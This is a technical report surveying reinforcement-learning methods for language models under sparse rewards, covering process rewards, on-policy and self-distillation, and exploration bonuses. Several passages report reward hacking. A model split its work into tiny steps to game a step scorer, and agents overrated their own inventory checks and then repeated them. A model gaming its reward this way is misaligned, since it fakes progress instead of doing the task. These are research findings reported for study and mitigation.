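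The best-known early version used human labels. Researchers had previously trained verifiers to predict whether a solution's final answer was correct. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) describes how, in 2023, Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI had people check every reasoning step and trained a verifier to predict their judgments. Performance improved by about 8% over a verifier trained on final answers. The extra training took about 0.001% of the computing used for pretraining, but it needed some 800,000 human step labels. Lightman and colleagues used the verifier to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them.

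Rollouts can replace the human labels. Math-Shepherd, a method from Peiyi Wang and colleagues, stops a solution after each step, has a model finish it several times, and checks the final answers. If 6 of 8 continuations are correct, the step gets a score of 0.75. *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* (2024) trains its verifier on these percentages instead of converting them to right or wrong. A ten-step solution with 8 continuations per step needs 80 extra rollouts. On hard problems, these labels also have the sparse reward problem they were meant to fix. If a correct step leaves the model with only a 0.5% chance of finishing the problem, there is a 96% chance that all 8 continuations will fail and the step will score 0.

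*AutoPSV* (2024) trains a verifier on final answers only, then applies it to unfinished solutions, so it needs no continuations. The verifier's score estimates the chance of reaching the right answer, and a sharp drop in that score from one step to the next marks the first error.

Amrith Setlur and colleagues argued in *Rewarding Progress* (2024) that the reward for a step should be the change in the chance of success, not the chance itself. If a step raises the chance from 40% to 70%, its reward is 0.3. If the next step merely restates it, the chance stays at 70% and the restatement receives nothing. A reward equal to the chance itself would give 0.7 for each restatement, so a model could collect reward by repeating itself, as the bicycle agent did by riding in circles. Setlur and colleagues measured the change by having a separate model finish the solutions, and reported that reinforcement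 learning became five to six times as sample-efficient as with a reward model for final answers.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved a version of this. If each action is rewarded by the change it causes in expected reward, measured under any policy, then the best policy for that process reward is also best for the final outcome. Rewarding the expected value itself can lead to a worse policy. In text, each token leads to one definite next state, so the change is r + V(s′) − V(s). This is the ordinary reward plus a potential-based bonus with Φ = V, which is why the best policy stays the same. Setlur and colleagues credit each step with only its own change, so the bonuses don't cancel in the update as they would if each step were also credited with all later changes.

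### When step feedback saves exponentially many attempts

In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) use step scores only to find the first mistake in a failed solution. Everything before the mistake is the good prefix. Their method, VPPO, assigns 1 to each token in a correct solution, α (usually 0.5) to each token in the good prefix of a wrong solution, and 0 to all other tokens. The training algorithm then subtracts the group's average.

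Suppose that all 16 attempts at a problem fail, each after getting the first 34% right. Under GRPO every advantage is 0, so the model learns nothing from them. It does learn something under VPPO, where the average reward is 0.5 × 0.34 = 0.17, so tokens before the mistake get an advantage of +0.33 and tokens from the mistake onwards get −0.17.

Liu and colleagues study a tree with H steps, two choices at each step and a single correct path, which is the maze from the start of this report. They prove that a standard algorithm needs at least on the order of 2ᴴ/H attempts with only a final reward, but on the order of H log H with the good-prefix reward. The good-prefix reward lets the robot learn one turn at a time instead of having to get all 20 right in one run. Half of its first runs get past the first junction, and once it reliably gets past that one, half of the following runs get past the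 second. A robot that remembered every correction would fail at most 20 times, because each failure would reveal the right turn at one more junction.

However, the proof assumes a detector that always finds the first wrong turn, and such a detector already contains the solution to the maze. The theorem shows how fast a learner can learn this information from the detector, but not where the detector gets it.

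*Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (Fu, Frans and colleagues, 2026) derives intermediate rewards from one worked solution per problem. It breaks the solution into reasoning points, such as a lemma or an intermediate result. Let φ(s) be the number of these points the model has reached in state s. The reward for each segment of the model's response is the increase over that segment, φ(s′) − φ(s). Reaching the final answer counts as reaching every point, so a model that finds a shorter route still gets the full reward.

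They compare the signal-to-noise ratio of the training update, which is the size of its average divided by its typical random error. Suppose a problem has n points, and the model reaches each point with probability p once it has reached the points on which that point depends. With only a final reward, the ratio shrinks in proportion to p^(n/2). The number of rollouts needed to average out the noise is proportional to one over the square of this ratio, so it grows as 1/pⁿ, like the number of attempts per success in the maze. If the reward is the share of points reached, credited to the whole response, the number of rollouts grows only in proportion to n, under some conditions on how the points depend on each other. If each segment gets its own credit, the number stays roughly constant as n grows when the points form a chain, and falls when they are independent.

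Unlike potential-based shaping, this method lets a failed attempt keep the reward for the points it reached. Fu and colleagues prove that the best policies still match those for the final reward, provided that some policy reaches the answer practically every time. Without this condition, this may not hold. For example, one policy might solve a problem half the time and otherwise reach no points, while another always reaches 9 of 10 points but never the answer. The first would average a reward of 0.5 and the second 0.9, so training would favour the policy that never succeeds.

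### When a final score is nearly as good

Jia and colleagues reach what looks like the opposite conclusion. They consider a fixed set of episodes, each with only a total score, and assume that the total is the sum of hidden rewards for the individual steps. Their method looks for step rewards whose sums best match the recorded totals. It then uses these as if someone had labelled every step. For any policy, the error in its predicted return is at most on the order of

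H^(3/2) · √(C · log(|R|/δ) / N)

Here H is the number of steps, N is the number of episodes, |R| is the number of candidate reward functions, and δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails. C, which measures coverage, is the largest ratio, across all states and actions, of how often the policy takes that action in that state to how often the recorded episodes do. The bound grows exponentially with H only if C does.

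Whether C does depends on how the task is structured. Suppose the robot walks through 20 rooms in a row. Each room has two doors, both leading to the next room, and one of them adds a twentieth of a point to a total that the robot sees only at the end. If past runs chose doors by coin flip, they used each door half the time, so C is 2. The robot doesn't need to see the best sequence of 20 doors, which has about a one-in-a-million chance of occurring in any run. For each room, it can compare the totals of runs that used the left door with those that used the right door, so outcome scores are nearly as good as step scores here.

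The original maze is a tree, since only one sequence of turns leads to each state. Coin-flip runs reach the charger once in 2²⁰ episodes on average, so C is 2²⁰ and the guarantee is useless. Liu and colleagues analysed this tree, so the two theorems don't conflict.

A language model's text has the same structure as the maze, because two different texts never lead to the same state. The reassuring result therefore doesn't help with long solutions unless different texts can count as the same state. Fu and colleagues assume this when they treat two different proofs of one lemma as the same reasoning point.

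*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) extended the analysis to a learner that gathers its own data. The learner needs on the order of C_cov · d · H³/ε² episodes to get within ε of the best return, where d measures how complicated the candidate functions are. C_cov, the coverability, is the coverage that the best possible single dataset could offer against every policy at once. In the maze it is again 2²⁰. The algorithm fits its estimates of the rewards and values together, because if it fitted the rewards first and explored afterwards, it could keep returning forever to states where it learns nothing.

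The same paper gives an example in which step feedback has an exponential advantage, even though an episode has only two steps and the learner knows exactly how the environment works. About d²/ε² episodes are enough when the learner sees a reward for each step, but the number needed grows exponentially in d when it sees only the total. The upper bound still holds in this example, so coverability must be enormous.

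The need for step rewards also depends on the training algorithm. In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer model to find paths through a network of 100 nodes. With Q-learning, which learns a value for each move from the estimated value of the next state, accuracy fell to almost zero when only a fully valid path was rewarded. The model chose each move from the current node and the target, so its position after an illegal jump was the same as after a legal move, and training could not trace the failure back to the jump. With a one-point penalty for each illegal move and a one-point reward for reaching the target, the model recovered the structure of the network. A policy gradient reached 100% accuracy on the training pairs without step rewards, but the model's paths gradually became less varied, until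 it produced only one for each pair.

### How the good-prefix method performs

In theory, the savings are exponential, but the measured gains on real maths are modest. Liu and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models on competition problems and tested them on eight benchmarks. All the methods in the table that use step scores rely on outside models to judge the steps. The first of these methods blends the average step score with the final reward, and the second rewards a wrong solution according to the share of its steps that were correct. Both apply the resulting reward to the whole response.

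| Average accuracy | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, final reward only | 33.7% | 36.6% | 42.9% |
| Average step score blended in | 31.8% | 35.2% | 39.8% |
| Share of correct steps | 32.4% | 35.0% | 43.1% |
| VPPO | 35.4% | 38.0% | 44.8% |

VPPO beat GRPO by 1.4 to 1.9 points, while the older ways of using step scores mostly did worse than using none. This partly supports the sceptics. DeepSeek's team, which dropped process rewards, might well have seen losses like those in the two middle rows. The results also suggest that how a method uses step scores matters as much as whether it has them.

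The researchers also found that 88% of 3,000 wrong solutions had at least one correct step, and that on average the first 34% of the steps were correct. On 30 competition problems, they cut off each of the model's failed attempts before its first error and had the model continue from each cut 32 times. This solved 8 problems that the model had failed in all 32 of its original attempts. The comparison favors the continuations, because 32 failed attempts can yield up to 1,024 of them, and a thousand fresh attempts might also have solved some of those 8 problems.

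### Noisy scores and gamed scores

The usual objection is that step scores are unreliable and that a model trained against them will learn to exploit their errors. Liu and colleagues tested their step scorer on 1,700 wrong solutions in which people had marked the first error. It found the exact step in 63.2% of cases, placed the error too early in 25.0% and too late in 7.3%, and found no error in 4.5%.

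They reply that some of these mistakes do more harm than others. If the scorer stops too early, the model gets credit for fewer correct steps than it deserves, but only for correct ones. If the scorer finds no error, the solution gets no bonus. Only stopping too late rewards a real mistake, so by their count the signal is harmless 92.7% of the time. That is a fair argument for using the location of the first error instead of raw scores. But the figure comes from a fixed set of solutions, so it can't show how well the scorer would judge text that a model has learned to write to score highly.

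The model found a loophole in the format rather than in the scorer's judgment. VPPO recognised steps by labels such as "Step 3", and every token before the first step with an error earned a bonus. The model learned to split its work into many tiny steps, so that the step with the error contained less text. Liu and colleagues then withheld the bonus from the last part of the text before that step, a stretch as long as the problem statement. The number of steps stopped growing and accuracy improved. They admit that the length of this stretch is a rule of thumb and that the method still depends on the step labels.

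Yao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Utilizing and Calibrating Hindsight Process Rewards via Reinforcement with Mutual Information Self-Evaluation*, found a similar problem with agents that play text-based games. After each episode, the agent's own model reviews what happened and marks every action +1 or −1. The model rated inventory checks too favorably, giving them +1 in 81% of cases. An agent trained on these marks spent 24% of its actions checking its inventory.

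Their remedy is a further reward for honest marking, based on the gap between the share of the available score that the agent earned and the share it gave itself. A gap of up to 0.1 earns +1, a gap of 0.6 or more earns −1, and gaps in between earn intermediate values. Across three kinds of task, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the environment's rewards alone succeeded on average 22.3% of the time in unfamiliar settings. Adding the agent's uncorrected marks raised this to 27.4%, even though they were biased, and the correction raised it to 30.5%. The correction compares only totals, so an agent that marks the wrong actions as good can still earn the reward if it marks the right number of them.

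### Correct steps and useful steps

A step can be correct without bringing the solver any closer to the answer. Fu and colleagues tested how much this matters on synthetic maths problems, controlling difficulty by the number of links between the given facts and the answer. One comparison method had a Gemini model judge whether each segment of a solution was logically consistent, while their own method had a Gemini model judge how many reasoning points the solution had reached. The table gives success rates after the same amount of training.

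| Reward | 8 links | 16 links | 24 links |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 13.4% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Final answer only | 68.4% | 8.4% | 9.1% |
| Logical consistency of each segment | 32.9% | 7.5% | 8.0% |
| Points reached, credited to the whole response | 75.8% | 33.4% | 8.9% |
| Points reached, credited to each segment | 65.2% | 41.5% | 19.1% |

Rewarding consistency did worse than rewarding only the final answer at every problem length. Rewarding progress helped a lot on the longer problems, where the model learned very little from the final reward. On the shortest problems, crediting each segment did slightly worse than using no step rewards, as one would expect if the model already receives the final reward often enough to learn from it.

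The results on real competition maths are less clear. After training on a set of hard problems, the point-matching model scored higher than GRPO on one 2025 contest (37.9% against 35.4%) but lower on another (53.5% against 56.0%). On problems selected because the starting model had failed to solve them in 16 tries, the method outperformed the strongest alternative, which starts the model partway through a worked solution.

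In that experiment, a model trained on responses of up to 4,000 tokens did better than one trained on up to 8,000 when both could use 16,000 in the test. The 4,000-token model never reached an answer in training, so it learned only from intermediate points. The 8,000-token model could sometimes reach one, and it began guessing early and stopping. Fu and colleagues think the pressure to finish within the limit caused this, though they haven't tested the explanation at larger scale.

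Point matching also needs a worked solution to every problem, and in the hardest experiment a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote them. The learner still writes its own attempts and, unlike in distillation, isn't trained to copy these solutions. But every problem must already have been solved, which rules out open research questions.

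## The view that a teacher or written feedback should replace the bare score

Point matching uses a stronger model's solution to measure a learner's progress, but the learner still receives only a number for each stretch of work. Other researchers think a failed attempt can provide much more information. If a program crashes because it divided by zero on line 73, a reward of 0 leaves out both the line and the cause. A stronger model could read the program and judge every token in it.

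Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) explains the idea through chess. Reinforcement learning is like playing without a coach, since the player learns the result of each game but not which moves caused it. Studying a grandmaster's games gives an example at every move, but mostly in positions that a novice never reaches. The alternative is a coach who grades each move in the novice's own games.

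### On-policy distillation step by step

Distillation trains one model, the student, to match the output of another, the teacher. In the older form, the student imitates text that the teacher wrote. The student may then make an early mistake that the teacher never makes, and from there it has no example to follow. On-policy distillation avoids this by training the student on text it wrote itself.

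1. The student writes a response to a problem.
2. The teacher assigns a probability to each token that the student chose, given everything before it. The teacher doesn't write anything, so this is cheap.
3. Each token gets its own advantage, Aₜ = log π_T(yₜ | sₜ) − log π(yₜ | sₜ), where yₜ is the token, sₜ is the problem plus the text so far, π_T is the teacher and π is the student.
4. The training algorithm makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

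For example, if the student gave its chosen token a probability of 60% and the teacher gives it 3%, the advantage is −3.0. If the student gave it 20% and the teacher gives it 80%, the advantage is +1.4. Averaged over the student's choices, the advantage is minus the KL divergence between student and teacher, so the goal of training is to bring this divergence to zero. The formula is GRPO's KL penalty with the teacher as the reference model and no reward.

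This signal doesn't disappear when every attempt fails. Suppose the robot in the maze picks each turn by coin flip, and a teacher assigns the correct turn a 95% probability at each junction. Each correct turn earns +0.64, and the first wrong one earns −2.30. After that the teacher is of little use, because no later turn can make the run succeed. Thinking Machines Lab gives a similar example with a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The student treated it as plain arithmetic, and the teacher's scores penalised the phrases that led to the mistake. The wrong final answer got no penalty, because it followed predictably from the text before it.

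On-policy distillation works only with a suitable teacher. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* identifies two conditions that a higher test score alone does not satisfy: the teacher and student must have compatible patterns of thinking, and the teacher must have abilities that the student has not already encountered in training.

### The saving over reinforcement learning

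The best-known comparison of compute comes from the Qwen3 team, whose figures Thinking Machines Lab cites. A student model trained to imitate teacher-written solutions scored 55.0% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). Starting from that same student, reinforcement learning reached 67.6% in 17,920 GPU-hours, while on-policy distillation reached 74.4% in 1,800 GPU-hours.

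Thinking Machines Lab then ran its own version with an 8-billion-parameter student that scored 60% on the same exam after imitating solutions to 400,000 problems. The student reached 70% in about 150 training steps. The company estimated that further imitation would have needed about 2 million problems to reach the same score. By that estimate, on-policy distillation used 9 times less computation if the teacher's solutions already existed, and about 30 times less if someone had to generate them. The estimate extends a trend line, so these ratios are less certain than Qwen's measurements.

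The largest saving came from a further experiment, in which the researchers trained a model on maths with rewards, then used it to teach a fresh copy of the starting model. The copy matched its teacher in under 10 steps, compared with 70 for the original training, and used 50 to 100 times less computation. Distillation reduced only the computation needed to teach the strategy to a second model, because the first model still had to find it through the 70 steps of reward training.

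In another test, the student trained on 5,120 rollouts of a single maths problem and roughly matched its teacher on AIME. One problem can't contain much mathematics, so nearly all of the information must have come from the teacher.

### Merging specialists into one model

By 2026 several developers were using this method to combine models. They use rewards to train a separate specialist for each kind of task, then distil all the specialists into one student. The student generates a response, and the specialist for that kind of task scores its tokens.

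*Motif 3* (2026) describes seven specialists, six of them trained with GRPO. When merging the specialists into one student, the developers switched off the automatic checks and needed only one response per problem, because the student no longer learned by comparing attempts within a group. Beam, the model with the very large reward-training budget, combines an expert in reasoning and agentic tasks with one in helpfulness, safety and conversation (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). Nemotron 3 Ultra adds an earlier version of the student as a teacher for areas that no specialist covers, which *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) describes as a guard against forgetting.

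*KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) merges five experts. It argues that simpler methods, such as averaging the experts' weights or training on their recorded outputs, can cause a "see-saw effect", where improving one skill damages another.

In *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging*, Xie, Friedman and colleagues (2026) found little sign that on-policy training has such an advantage. They compared four ways of distilling specialists into models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, tuning each method separately. All four methods, including plain imitation of the specialists' successful outputs, reached nearly the same accuracy. On-policy distillation took 14.8 times as many training GPU-hours as imitation in one set of tasks and 23.1 times as many in another, where every rollout needed a live environment. When they retuned four published comparisons, the reported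 advantage of on-policy training shrank in each. Changing the learning rate alone could shift the score for imitation by up to 11.3 points.

This seems to contradict Thinking Machines Lab, which found that imitation took more compute than the alternative. This may partly be because Xie and colleagues' specialists all started from the same model as the student, so their outputs were already close to what the student would write. In addition, Thinking Machines Lab measured the compute needed for a late improvement, when imitation was already giving diminishing returns. Xie and colleagues found that, with larger teachers, imitation passed on more of the specialists' skills but did more damage to the student's other abilities.

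### Which model should get the rewards?

Problems with reliable answers are often scarce, so a developer has to decide which model to train on them. In *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation*, Sang, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of using the same problems to improve a 1.7-billion-parameter student. They either trained the student directly with GRPO or trained an 8-billion-parameter teacher and then distilled it into the student. During distillation, the student learned first from the teacher's text, so that the two models' outputs overlapped more, and then from the teacher's scores on the student's own text.

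| How the student learned | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO on the student itself | 75.9% | 19.8% |
| Distillation from the off-the-shelf teacher | 71.5% | 15.0% |
| Distillation from the reward-trained teacher | 79.3% | 25.2% |
| Same teacher, scores on the student's text only | 77.6% | 23.0% |
| Same teacher, teacher's text only | 76.0% | 22.4% |

Training the teacher first worked best, but only because the teacher had learned from rewards. An off-the-shelf teacher almost five times the student's size did worse than no teacher. The ranking was the same for a Llama student with a 70-billion-parameter teacher, and for a coding model.

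The student still benefited from rewards after distillation. In a separate test, Sang and colleagues used half the problems to train the teacher and distill it into the student, which brought the student to 75.4% on MATH-500. GRPO on the other half then raised it to 78.5%, while further training on the old problems reached only 75.7%. Using every problem for the teacher was still slightly better, at 79.3%. These comparisons hold the number of problems fixed but not the amount of computing, and training an 8-billion-parameter teacher takes much more of it than training the small student alone.

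### A model as its own teacher

The most capable model has no stronger model to learn from. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) therefore use the same model as both student and teacher, and give it extra information when it acts as the teacher. They call this method Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO).

The model first answers a question x. The environment returns feedback f, such as an error message, or a correct answer from another attempt in the same group. The model then reads the question and the feedback together and assigns new probabilities to the tokens it has already written. The advantage of each token is

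Aₜ = log π(yₜ | x, f, earlier text) − log π(yₜ | x, earlier text)

In one example, the model had to write a function returning all numbers from 1 to n, and its answer included n. The feedback was "Don't include n," without a corrected program. With this feedback in its context, the model gave a lower probability to the part of the code that set the end of the range, while the probabilities of most other tokens barely changed.

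On recent problems from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming contest questions, SDPO reached 48.8% with an 8-billion-parameter model, compared with 41.2% for GRPO. It matched GRPO's final score with a quarter of the attempts. The advantage was small in the smallest Qwen3 models, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model from an older family did worse with SDPO than with GRPO. This makes sense, since a model has to be able to interpret error messages to learn from them.

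*SRPO* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) replaces the error message with a reflection. After an attempt, the model writes two to five points on what went wrong and what to do instead, and the version of the model that sees these points becomes the teacher. The paper reports 73.3% on AIME 2024, against 68.0% for GRPO and 70.0% for distillation from a larger model. The exam has only 30 problems, so the 3.3-point lead over distillation is one problem. The comparison scores, including the starting point of 60%, also match those Thinking Machines Lab had published, so it is hard to tell how much of the comparison is new. Among the reflections that failed, 42% gave generic advice and 35% misdiagnosed the mistake.

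### Self-distillation on unseen problems

Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, noticed that SDPO's coding experiment had trained and tested the model on the same problems, holding back only some of the test cases. They repeated the experiment with half the problems set aside. GRPO raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score on the unseen problems by 3.7 points, while SDPO lowered it by 2.5. Two other models showed the same pattern. SDPO learned faster at first on the training problems but produced fewer distinct solutions to them, which suggests memorisation.

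The result was similar on science questions. Training with SDPO on one science subject lowered average accuracy in the other areas tested by 7.1 to 16.6 points, while GRPO raised it slightly.

Adhinarta and colleagues also tested On-Policy Self-Distillation, in which the teacher is given a reference solution. Giving it the solution to a different problem, or no solution, worked about as well. Most of the large gains came because the teacher ran in a mode that reasons at length before answering, and the student learned to do the same.

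They then compared each method's update with the direction that would raise the reward on unseen problems. SDPO's updates were far more consistent from run to run than GRPO's, as its supporters would expect from a richer signal. But on the 8-billion-parameter model, SDPO's updates pointed partly away from that direction.

The retest covers two methods and models of up to 14 billion parameters. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) proves that existing self-distillation objectives have limitations and proposes a replacement with a guarantee of improvement. The paper reports better results for the replacement than for SDPO and GRPO, but Adhinarta and colleagues didn't test it.

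### Training the critic

Written comments may also fail because the model that writes them hasn't been trained to write helpful ones. *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback* (Singh, Sredharan and colleagues, 2026) trains a critic to do this. One model answers, the critic comments, and the first model tries again. Both models are rewarded only if the second answer is correct, so the critic gets no reward for an accurate comment that doesn't lead to a correct answer.

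On MATH-500, a small model scored 36.6% after ordinary reward training, 39.6% with comments from a fixed critic and 46.6% with comments from a trained critic. The last two figures include a critic's help at test time, so they don't measure what the model can do alone. The trained critic also depends on the sparse reward, because it can't learn which comments are useful if no second attempt ever succeeds.

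### Written reflections against plain retrying

A comment can also make the next attempt worse by misleading the model. *VRL-Bench* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, 2026) measured this by giving agents up to six attempts at computer tasks. One group tried again with no memory of earlier failures. The others kept notes using one of three methods. Reflexion keeps a list of reflections, Dynamic Cheatsheet rewrites a running summary, and ACE adds entries to a playbook. All the groups shared the same first attempt. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved on MiniWoB, a set of small browser tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop.

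| Task and model | Retry | Reflexion | Dynamic Cheatsheet | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniWoB, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.3 | 88.9 | 85.8 | 89.4 |
| MiniWoB, GPT-5.4 nano | 82.5 | 85.9 | 81.6 | 84.5 |
| MiniWoB, GLM-4.7-FlashX | 82.5 | 81.2 | 79.2 | 82.7 |
| WebShop, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 45.0 | 51.0 | 46.0 | 59.0 |
| WebShop, GPT-5.4 nano | 39.0 | 55.0 | 45.0 | 50.0 |
| WebShop, GLM-4.7-FlashX | 50.0 | 46.0 | 39.0 | 45.0 |

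None of the three methods beat plain retrying in all six settings, but ACE came closest, with five. Dynamic Cheatsheet and ACE were designed to carry lessons from one task to another, so testing them on repeated attempts at a single task may understate their value.

In a separate experiment with simulated household tasks, Bai and colleagues varied how often the agent saw its reflections. It solved 76.1% of tasks when it always saw them, 74.6% when it never did, and 81.3% when each new attempt had a 75% chance of including them. The tasks it solved when it always saw them also differed partly from those it solved when it never did. Their own method, which has a model divide the remaining attempts between following up old ideas and trying new ones, beat retrying in all six settings.

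The agents' weights stayed fixed, so these results don't directly test training methods such as SRPO. But they do show that a model's account of its own failure is often a poor guide, and SRPO trains on such accounts.

### Where the first teacher comes from

A teacher can pass on a solution only after something has found it. Thinking Machines Lab accepts this, describing reinforcement learning as a search for strategies and distillation as a shortcut for learning them once they are found. The specialists in merged models mostly learned from rewards, as did the only teachers that helped Sang and colleagues' student. In these cases the developer still has to solve the sparse reward problem, but only once, on the model with the best chance of success.

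Self-distillation from error messages is the best candidate for an exception, because it can start before the first success. Hübotter and colleagues tested it on nine programming questions that the model solved less than once in about 2,100 attempts. They trained the model on each question separately, using only the feedback from its failures. Within 2,750 attempts, it found a solution 53.2% of the time, compared with 41.5% for repeated sampling from the unchanged model. After 321 attempts, it solved one question that repeated sampling never solved. Even when shown the feedback, the unchanged model usually couldn't solve these questions, so the gain came from many small corrections.

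Memorisation is not a problem here because the aim is to solve one particular question. But nine questions is a small sample, and Hübotter and colleagues kept only those that at least one method had solved. The approach also depends on the feedback the environment provides. A failed test can show which input broke the program and what the output should have been. In the maze, the robot learns only that it has reached a dead end, which it could also learn from a reward of 0.

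## The view that exploration is the bottleneck

Some researchers study how a learner finds its first success, since teachers and final rewards both depend on one. In the maze of 20 junctions, they would ask how the robot should choose its turns before it has seen the charger.

Researchers first worked on exploration in video games and simulated robots, where they made a lot of progress. Much of what they found is hard to apply to language models, largely because there are far more possible texts than places in a game.

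### Bonuses for new places

The oldest approach pays the learner for novelty. It counts its visits N(s) to each state s and adds a bonus to the ordinary reward:

bonus = β / √N(s)

Here β sets the size of the bonus. The bonus shrinks as a state becomes familiar, so the learner moves on to other states. Unlike reward shaping, this method doesn't require the designer to guess where the goal is.

Plain counting fails in a video game, because exactly the same screen rarely appears twice. In *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016) replaced the count with a pseudo-count. They trained a model that gives each screen a probability ρ, based on the screens so far. Seeing the screen once more raises this probability to ρ′, and the pseudo-count is

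N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

If a screen appeared 3 times among the first 100, and the model only records frequencies, then ρ is 3/100, ρ′ is 4/101, and N̂ is exactly 3. A model that generalises also gives some probability to screens that resemble familiar ones. A slightly different view of a familiar room therefore earns only a small bonus, even if the learner has never seen that exact screen.

The standard test was Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which a character crosses rooms full of traps and rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. Most earlier agents scored close to zero. An agent with the pseudo-count bonus learned to get through 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level, and its best run scored 6,600 points.

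Prediction error is another measure of novelty. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) used two neural networks. The first has fixed random weights, and the second learns to reproduce the first one's output on the screens the agent has visited. The agent's bonus is the second network's squared error, which is small on familiar screens and large on new ones. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent averaged 8,152 points, compared with 2,497 for the same algorithm without a bonus and 4,753 for human players. Even without the game's own rewards, the agent found more than half of the rooms.

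Some of the progress in these years came from better learning algorithms rather than better bonuses. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) added several bonuses to the same strong learning algorithm and found that the 2016 pseudo-counts matched the newer ones, at about 5,000 points. The test left out other parts of Burda and colleagues' training method, so it probably understates their result. Work on the bonus continues with *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025), which draws the target values from a normal distribution instead of using one fixed output, to make the bonus more consistent.

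### The noisy television

A more obvious use of prediction error is to reward the agent for wrongly predicting the next screen, but this can fail if the agent comes across a television showing static. It can never predict the next frame, so it can earn the bonus forever by watching.

Burda and colleagues saw this happen in Montezuma's Revenge. They had set the game to repeat the agent's previous action at random times, a standard way to stop agents from memorising a sequence of actions. An agent at the boundary between two rooms then couldn't predict which room it would be in next. It went back and forth between them and averaged 400 points. The random network avoids this problem because its output for a given screen is always the same, so the second network can learn it.

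Their own agent rarely saved keys for later, which it had to do to finish the first level. The level has four keys and six doors, each key works only once, and the agent needs two keys for the last two doors. Opening the earlier doors earns points at once, and the bonus was too small to make up for the points lost by saving keys. Burda and colleagues concluded that their method explores the effects of short-term decisions well but doesn't coordinate decisions over a long period.

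### Returning before exploring

*First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020; published in *Nature* in 2021) attributes poor exploration to two other faults. An agent may lose track of a promising area before it has finished exploring it, or it may remember the area but fail to get back because the random actions it takes to explore throw it off course. The paper's method, Go-Explore, first returns the agent to a promising area without exploring along the way, then explores from there.

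1. Keep an archive of the places reached so far, together with the best known route to each. Similar screens count as one place.
2. Choose a place from the archive, favouring promising ones, and restore the game to the moment saved there.
3. Take random actions from that point.
4. Add any new places to the archive, and replace a stored route if the new one is better.

This produces routes, which are fixed lists of actions that fail as soon as something unexpected happens in the game. In a second phase, Go-Explore therefore uses the routes as demonstrations to train an ordinary policy on the game with random disturbances added.

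| Montezuma's Revenge | Average score |
|---|---|
| Bonus for failing to predict the next screen | 400 |
| No bonus | 2,497 |
| Human players | 4,753 |
| Random network distillation | 8,152 |
| Go-Explore, places defined by shrunken screens | 43,791 |
| Go-Explore, places defined by room, position, level and keys | 1,731,645 |

The last score is above the human record of 1.2 million and about 40 times the score in the row above. The main difference between the two versions is the rule for what counts as the same place. Go-Explore's advantage also depends on saving and restoring the simulator's state, which is possible in most games but not with a real robot.

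In another test, a simulated robot arm had to put an object on a particular shelf and received a reward only when it succeeded. A standard algorithm received no reward in a billion frames of training. An agent with a count-based bonus also received none, although it used the same definition of places as Go-Explore and about 50 times as many frames. Go-Explore found successful routes to all four shelves, and the policies trained on them succeeded in 99% of trials.

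### Relabelling a failure as a success

*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) presents an algorithm that learns from failed episodes, much as a hockey player who misses the net to the right still learns how to hit a net placed further right. The policy receives a goal as part of its input. After a failed episode, the algorithm stores one copy with the original goal and another with the state the agent reached as the goal. The second copy counts as a success, and the learner trains on both.

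The simplest test in "Hindsight Experience Replay" is a row of n bits, each 0 or 1. The agent flips one bit at a time and must turn a random starting row into a random target row. It receives −1 at every step until it succeeds. With 40 bits there are about a trillion possible rows, so a learner that acts at random almost never sees any other reward. A standard algorithm, DQN, solved the task only up to 13 bits. With relabelling, which treats the row an episode ended on as if it had been the target, DQN easily solved the task up to 50 bits. The relabelled episodes taught it how flipping a bit changes the row, and that knowledge applies to every target.

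Andrychowicz and colleagues point out that a novelty bonus would not help in the bit-flipping task. The agent already visits many different rows of bits, but there are far too many to search. *Hindsight policy gradients* (2017) extended relabelling to policy gradients. With 8 bits, one version learned more than 400 training batches sooner than methods without relabelling, although its policy later got worse. With 16 bits, relabelling made learning stable and sample-efficient.

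Relabelling works only if someone can identify which goal a failed attempt achieved. This is easy when the goal is a row of bits or the position of a box. A wrong answer to a maths problem may be the right answer to a different problem, but usually nobody knows which one.

### Standard remedies on hard maths problems

Novelty bonuses save the most effort when many routes lead to the same few places, as in a game with 24 rooms. In the maze, as in text, no two routes meet. Even a robot that never repeated a dead end would still need about 524,000 episodes on average, half as many as a robot that chooses its turns at random. Researchers who train language models therefore usually encourage varied token choices instead.

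Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) tested in *POPE* whether this helps on problems that a model almost never solves. They chose maths problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model, had failed in all 128 attempts. These problems may not be impossible for the model, since a model with a 1% chance of solving a problem would still fail 128 times in a row about 28% of the time. They then tried three common remedies.

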